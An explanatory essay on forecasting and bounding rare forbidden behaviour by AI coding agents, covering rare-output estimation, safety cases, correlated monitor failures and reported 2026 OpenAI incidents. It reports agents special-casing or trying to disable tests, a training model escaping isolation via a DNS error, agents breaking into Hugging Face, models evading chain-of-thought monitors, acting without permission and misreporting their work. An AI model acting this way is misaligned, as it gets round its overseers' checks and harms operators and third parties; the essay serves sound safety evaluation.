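Even if nobody can prove that a model never does something, it may be possible to estimate how rarely it does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several ways of doing this for outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Each method estimates how often a small transformer, given random inputs from a specified distribution, assigns the highest probability to a chosen token that it almost never produces.

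Some methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for finding those inputs more often than they normally occur. If the search finds an input with probability 1/100, and the input normally occurs with probability 1/1,000,000, that input counts as only 1/10,000 of a case. Other methods run the model on ordinary inputs, split each input's final activations into two parts, and combine the first part from one input with the second part from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

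The search methods did better. On two small models, the best one had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best activation method. Giving the same estimate every time scored 6.5 and 6.9.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how both approaches fail. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that works, so its estimate is zero, which is the most dangerous error for an operator. Recombining activations assumes that the two parts vary independently, and when they don't, it mostly overestimates the risk. The paper instead breaks a rare event into stages. If one input in ten reaches the first level of a danger score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, multiplying the fractions for six levels gives an estimate of one in a million without requiring a million samples.

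The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where Wu and Hilton work, has since tried to avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the inputs collectively by their averages, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. They then calculate how each layer changes this description, through to the output. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

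These networks were untrained, with random weights and plain layers of neurons without attention. Their inputs were random numbers from a known distribution. The team hopes that developers could one day use such estimates during training to make catastrophic outputs much rarer. That would require the method to work on trained networks, whose weights have a structure that the theory doesn't cover.

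All these techniques produce estimates, which can be too low, so none of them gives a bound by itself. They also need a formal description of the inputs, which an operator can't write for the files, messages and error reports that a coding agent will encounter. The harm the operator fears also seldom consists of a single token.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three components that a full guarantee would require. A world model describes how the system's actions affect everything relevant to safety. A safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of a violation rather than a promise of perfect safety.

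Read-only test files are a small example of the same scheme. The world model describes who can change which file, the specification is that the tests stay the same, and the verifier is whoever checks the permissions. These parts are simple here, but the proposal aims to do the same for capable systems in open environments, where each part becomes difficult. A specification that forbids only deleting records lets an agent corrupt them instead. The verifier may have to establish facts about a large network, which nobody can yet do.

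The world model is the hardest to defend, because the proof can't show what the model omits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the model need only describe as much of the world as the specification and the system's use require. But an agent that searches for unusual methods will tend to find effects the designers thought irrelevant. If the designers of the July test had modelled the package store as only a source of software, a verifier could have proved that the agents were isolated from one another when in fact they were not.

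An operator can include this doubt in the guarantee:

P(harm) ≤ P(violation according to the world model) + P(the world model is wrong in a way that matters).

If the proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out an important route, the operator can claim a limit no lower than about 1 percent. Reducing the first term to one in a billion would barely change that limit. Closing the network connection might lower it more, because it would remove many of the routes the model could have left out.

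## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to run the system

After counting the methods an agent has used before, reading its plans and closing off some routes, the operator still has to decide whether to run it. Writing down a forecast first helps the operator compare it with what happens, and keeps them from claiming later that they expected something they didn't.

### A written forecast for the coding agent

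Suppose an operator wants the coding agent to fix the next 200 bugs in a billing program. The test files and their settings are read-only, and the agent has no network connection or database password. The operator has already run it 400 times on old bugs under the same conditions, and a reviewer has sorted those runs by method, using the commands and the changed files. The operator then writes down a probability for each kind of method on the next run:

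| Method | Permitted? | Probability | Evidence | Observation that stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | Yes | 92% | 368 of 400 trial runs | None |
| Report that it can't find a repair | Yes | 4% | 17 trial runs | None |
| Write special cases for the tested inputs | No | 3% | 13 trial runs | The reasoning or the code singles out a test input |
| Try to edit or disable the tests | No | 0.5% | 2 trial runs, both blocked by the file permissions | Any attempt to write to the tests or their settings |
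| Anything else | No | 0.5% | None in 400 runs, which allows up to about 0.75% | An attempt to open a connection, gain permissions or leave a program running |

If a run fits several rows, the reviewer puts it in the lowest one. The last row is there because earlier lists of methods left out so many. Nobody can describe a method they haven't imagined, so the operator stops the run when the agent tries to get resources that such a method would probably need.

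Other evidence can change the probabilities for a particular task. For example, if the agent's plan mentions a test input, the operator can use the rate of special-casing among trial runs with similar plans.

The batch also needs a stopping rule. Together, the excluded methods are estimated to account for 4 percent of runs. If that estimate is right and the runs are independent, there is less than a 1 percent chance that four or more of the first 20 runs will use an excluded method. The operator can agree beforehand to stop the batch at the fourth such run and find out what has changed since the trials.

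In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing work when the evidence is unclear. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff should pause the activity when an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Lower is better for both.

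If an event's true probability is r, the expected Brier score is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

This is smallest when p equals r, so a forecaster does best by stating what they believe. The same is true of the logarithmic score.

Suppose 8 of the 200 runs use an excluded method. The operator's forecast was 4 percent, and two more confident colleagues gave 0.1 percent and zero. Their average scores are:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
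|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0384 | 0.168 |
| 0.1% | 0.0399 | 0.277 |
| 0% | 0.0400 | Infinite |

The Brier score hardly separates the three forecasts, although one colleague underestimated the rate by a factor of 40. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, which makes it more useful for rare methods. It also penalizes anyone who wrongly calls a method impossible.

Neither score is much use for judging forecasts of the rarest methods. A batch of 200 runs has about a 37 percent chance of containing no case of a method with a rate of 0.5 percent, and about a 90 percent chance if the rate is 0.05 percent. Seeing no cases therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 2.5. A good score also doesn't mean the agent is safe to run. Someone who correctly forecasts a 30 percent chance of deleted data will score well, but the operator should still leave the agent switched off.

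### When two checks fail together

Several checks that agree seem to provide strong evidence, but they may share a weakness. Suppose a probe and a monitor that reads the chain of thought each miss 20 percent of bad runs, and an alarm from either one stops the run. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent of bad runs.

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both checks in 10 percent of bad runs. For each check to miss 20 percent overall, it must miss about 11.1 percent of the remaining runs, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 is 0.20. If the checks are independent in those remaining runs, the share that both miss is

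0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² ≈ 11 percent.

Of 1,000 bad runs, about 111 would go unnoticed instead of 40. Adding a third check with the same weakness would only lower that number to about 101, because the shared cause would make it fail too.

Evaluation awareness could plausibly make the test and the monitor fail together, because a model that recognises a trial may behave well and write innocent reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and a better ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mistaken beliefs could also defeat both checks, because an agent that thinks a forbidden method is legitimate may show no sign of wrongdoing in its reasoning or activations.

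Checks may also depend on the same records. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even monitors with different designs would all miss actions that never reach them.

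The 4 percent figure also assumes that either check can stop the run. In OpenAI's system, activation classifiers select activity for automated investigators to examine. If the investigators examine only what the classifiers select, and each stage misses 20 percent of the bad runs that reach it, the two stages together catch 64 percent of bad runs (0.8 × 0.8) and miss 36 percent.

To test whether the two checks miss bad runs independently, an operator can apply both to the same set of known bad runs and count the runs that both miss. If their separate miss rates predict four such runs in 100 for independent checks, finding 11 would suggest a shared cause. But the result covers only the kinds of bad run in the set.

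### Safety cases

A forecast of methods is only part of the argument for running a system. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out the full argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

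For the coding agent, the main claim might be that customers won't lose billing records. The operator could support it by claiming that the agent can't reach the database and that a tested backup exists. The evidence would be a review of the agent's permissions and a record of a successful restoration. Critics can then attack a particular claim or show that the claims together don't support the conclusion. The argument applies only in this context, so it wouldn't justify giving the same agent a database password.

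*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Arguments from inability or control can succeed without predicting the system's methods, but an argument from trustworthiness requires such a prediction, because the developer accepts that the system has a dangerous method available and claims that it won't use it.

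In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers couldn't rule out its ability to cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on capability tests, or undermine monitoring. They can't simply argue that such a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and have to show that their other evidence would hold up if the model tried to mislead them.

OpenAI proposed its own guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

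The proposed documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends checking training tasks for rewards that reinforce cheating, setting levels of evaluation awareness that would block a run, and hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it. It also recommends using model versions saved during frontier training runs to attack the containment and find its gaps, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

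Several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers' performance reviews would cover the safety case and the response to any incident, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a barrier stops it. This matters to a forecaster because a blocked attempt shows what the agent would do if the barrier failed.

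By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access. The company therefore depends more on correctly predicting a model's methods as the model gains ways to do damage.

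### The September pause

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Only the first of these reasons concerned methods that agents had used.

A model's method prompted the next pause. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a DNS configuration error and reached a public chatbot. DNS is the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release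 over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The August rule called for a pause within half an hour if the reviewer couldn't dismiss the alert. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts wouldn't have helped, because someone had begun to review this one. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI later built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order.

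One escape was enough to refute the claim that the model couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI responded mainly by repairing the barriers. It had teams of agents try to break out of the research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

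OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There might still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported on them in October.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the monitoring would catch a similar attack. It is weaker evidence that it would catch methods its designers haven't seen, because they already knew about this attack.

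### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. The company based its decision on internal tests of behaviour, which showed faults in the model's methods. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done.

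Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may complete more repairs, but it may also treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar is particularly high for release to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

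GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had shown similar faults in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model's reasoning sometimes identified an action as out of scope, but the model took the action anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran those tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

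OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, it performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the September model, but was still more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Without a numerical threshold stated in advance, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short of the bar or by how much GPT-6.2 cleared it.

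### How much proof to demand

Some critics object to running a powerful system that its makers don't understand. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party. According to the motion, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI provides its service "without fully knowing how it works". The best argument for requiring an understanding of a model's internals before high-stakes use is that a model that behaves well in tests may be reliable, or may behave well only when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind may not show which is true.

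Employers trust people with money, machinery and patients without understanding their brains. They check references, start new staff on limited duties, audit their work and gradually give them more permissions. An operator can treat an agent similarly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something close to a probation period. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

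The comparison with staff has limits. An employer who finds one dishonest clerk can usually still trust the others, but thousands of copies of a model share the same weights and may share the same fault. A new version can also replace every copy overnight, and the operator then has a track record only for the old version.

A strict requirement to understand a model's internals would rule out high-stakes use of today's large models, because nobody can yet explain them completely. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence, and they list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

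METR has proposed an intermediate standard for systems that have already misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for what reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the planned fix addresses the cause. They could do this without fully understanding the network, though it might take months.

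OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, a logarithmic score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become able to use new methods without crossing the threshold.

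How much proof an operator needs also depends on the possible damage. Suppose a run saves $200 of a developer's time, and deleting the customer database would cost $1 million. The run is worth the risk only if the chance of deletion is below 1 in 5,000. A record of 1,000 clean runs can't establish that, because it is consistent with a deletion rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. If a tested backup cuts the loss to $10,000, the limit rises to 1 in 50. The same record is then more than enough, if the trial runs resemble real use.

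This calculation is harder to defend when someone else bears the loss. Sean Heelan, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a company should train its models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the company could and did pay for all the damage, but not if the damage might be catastrophic.
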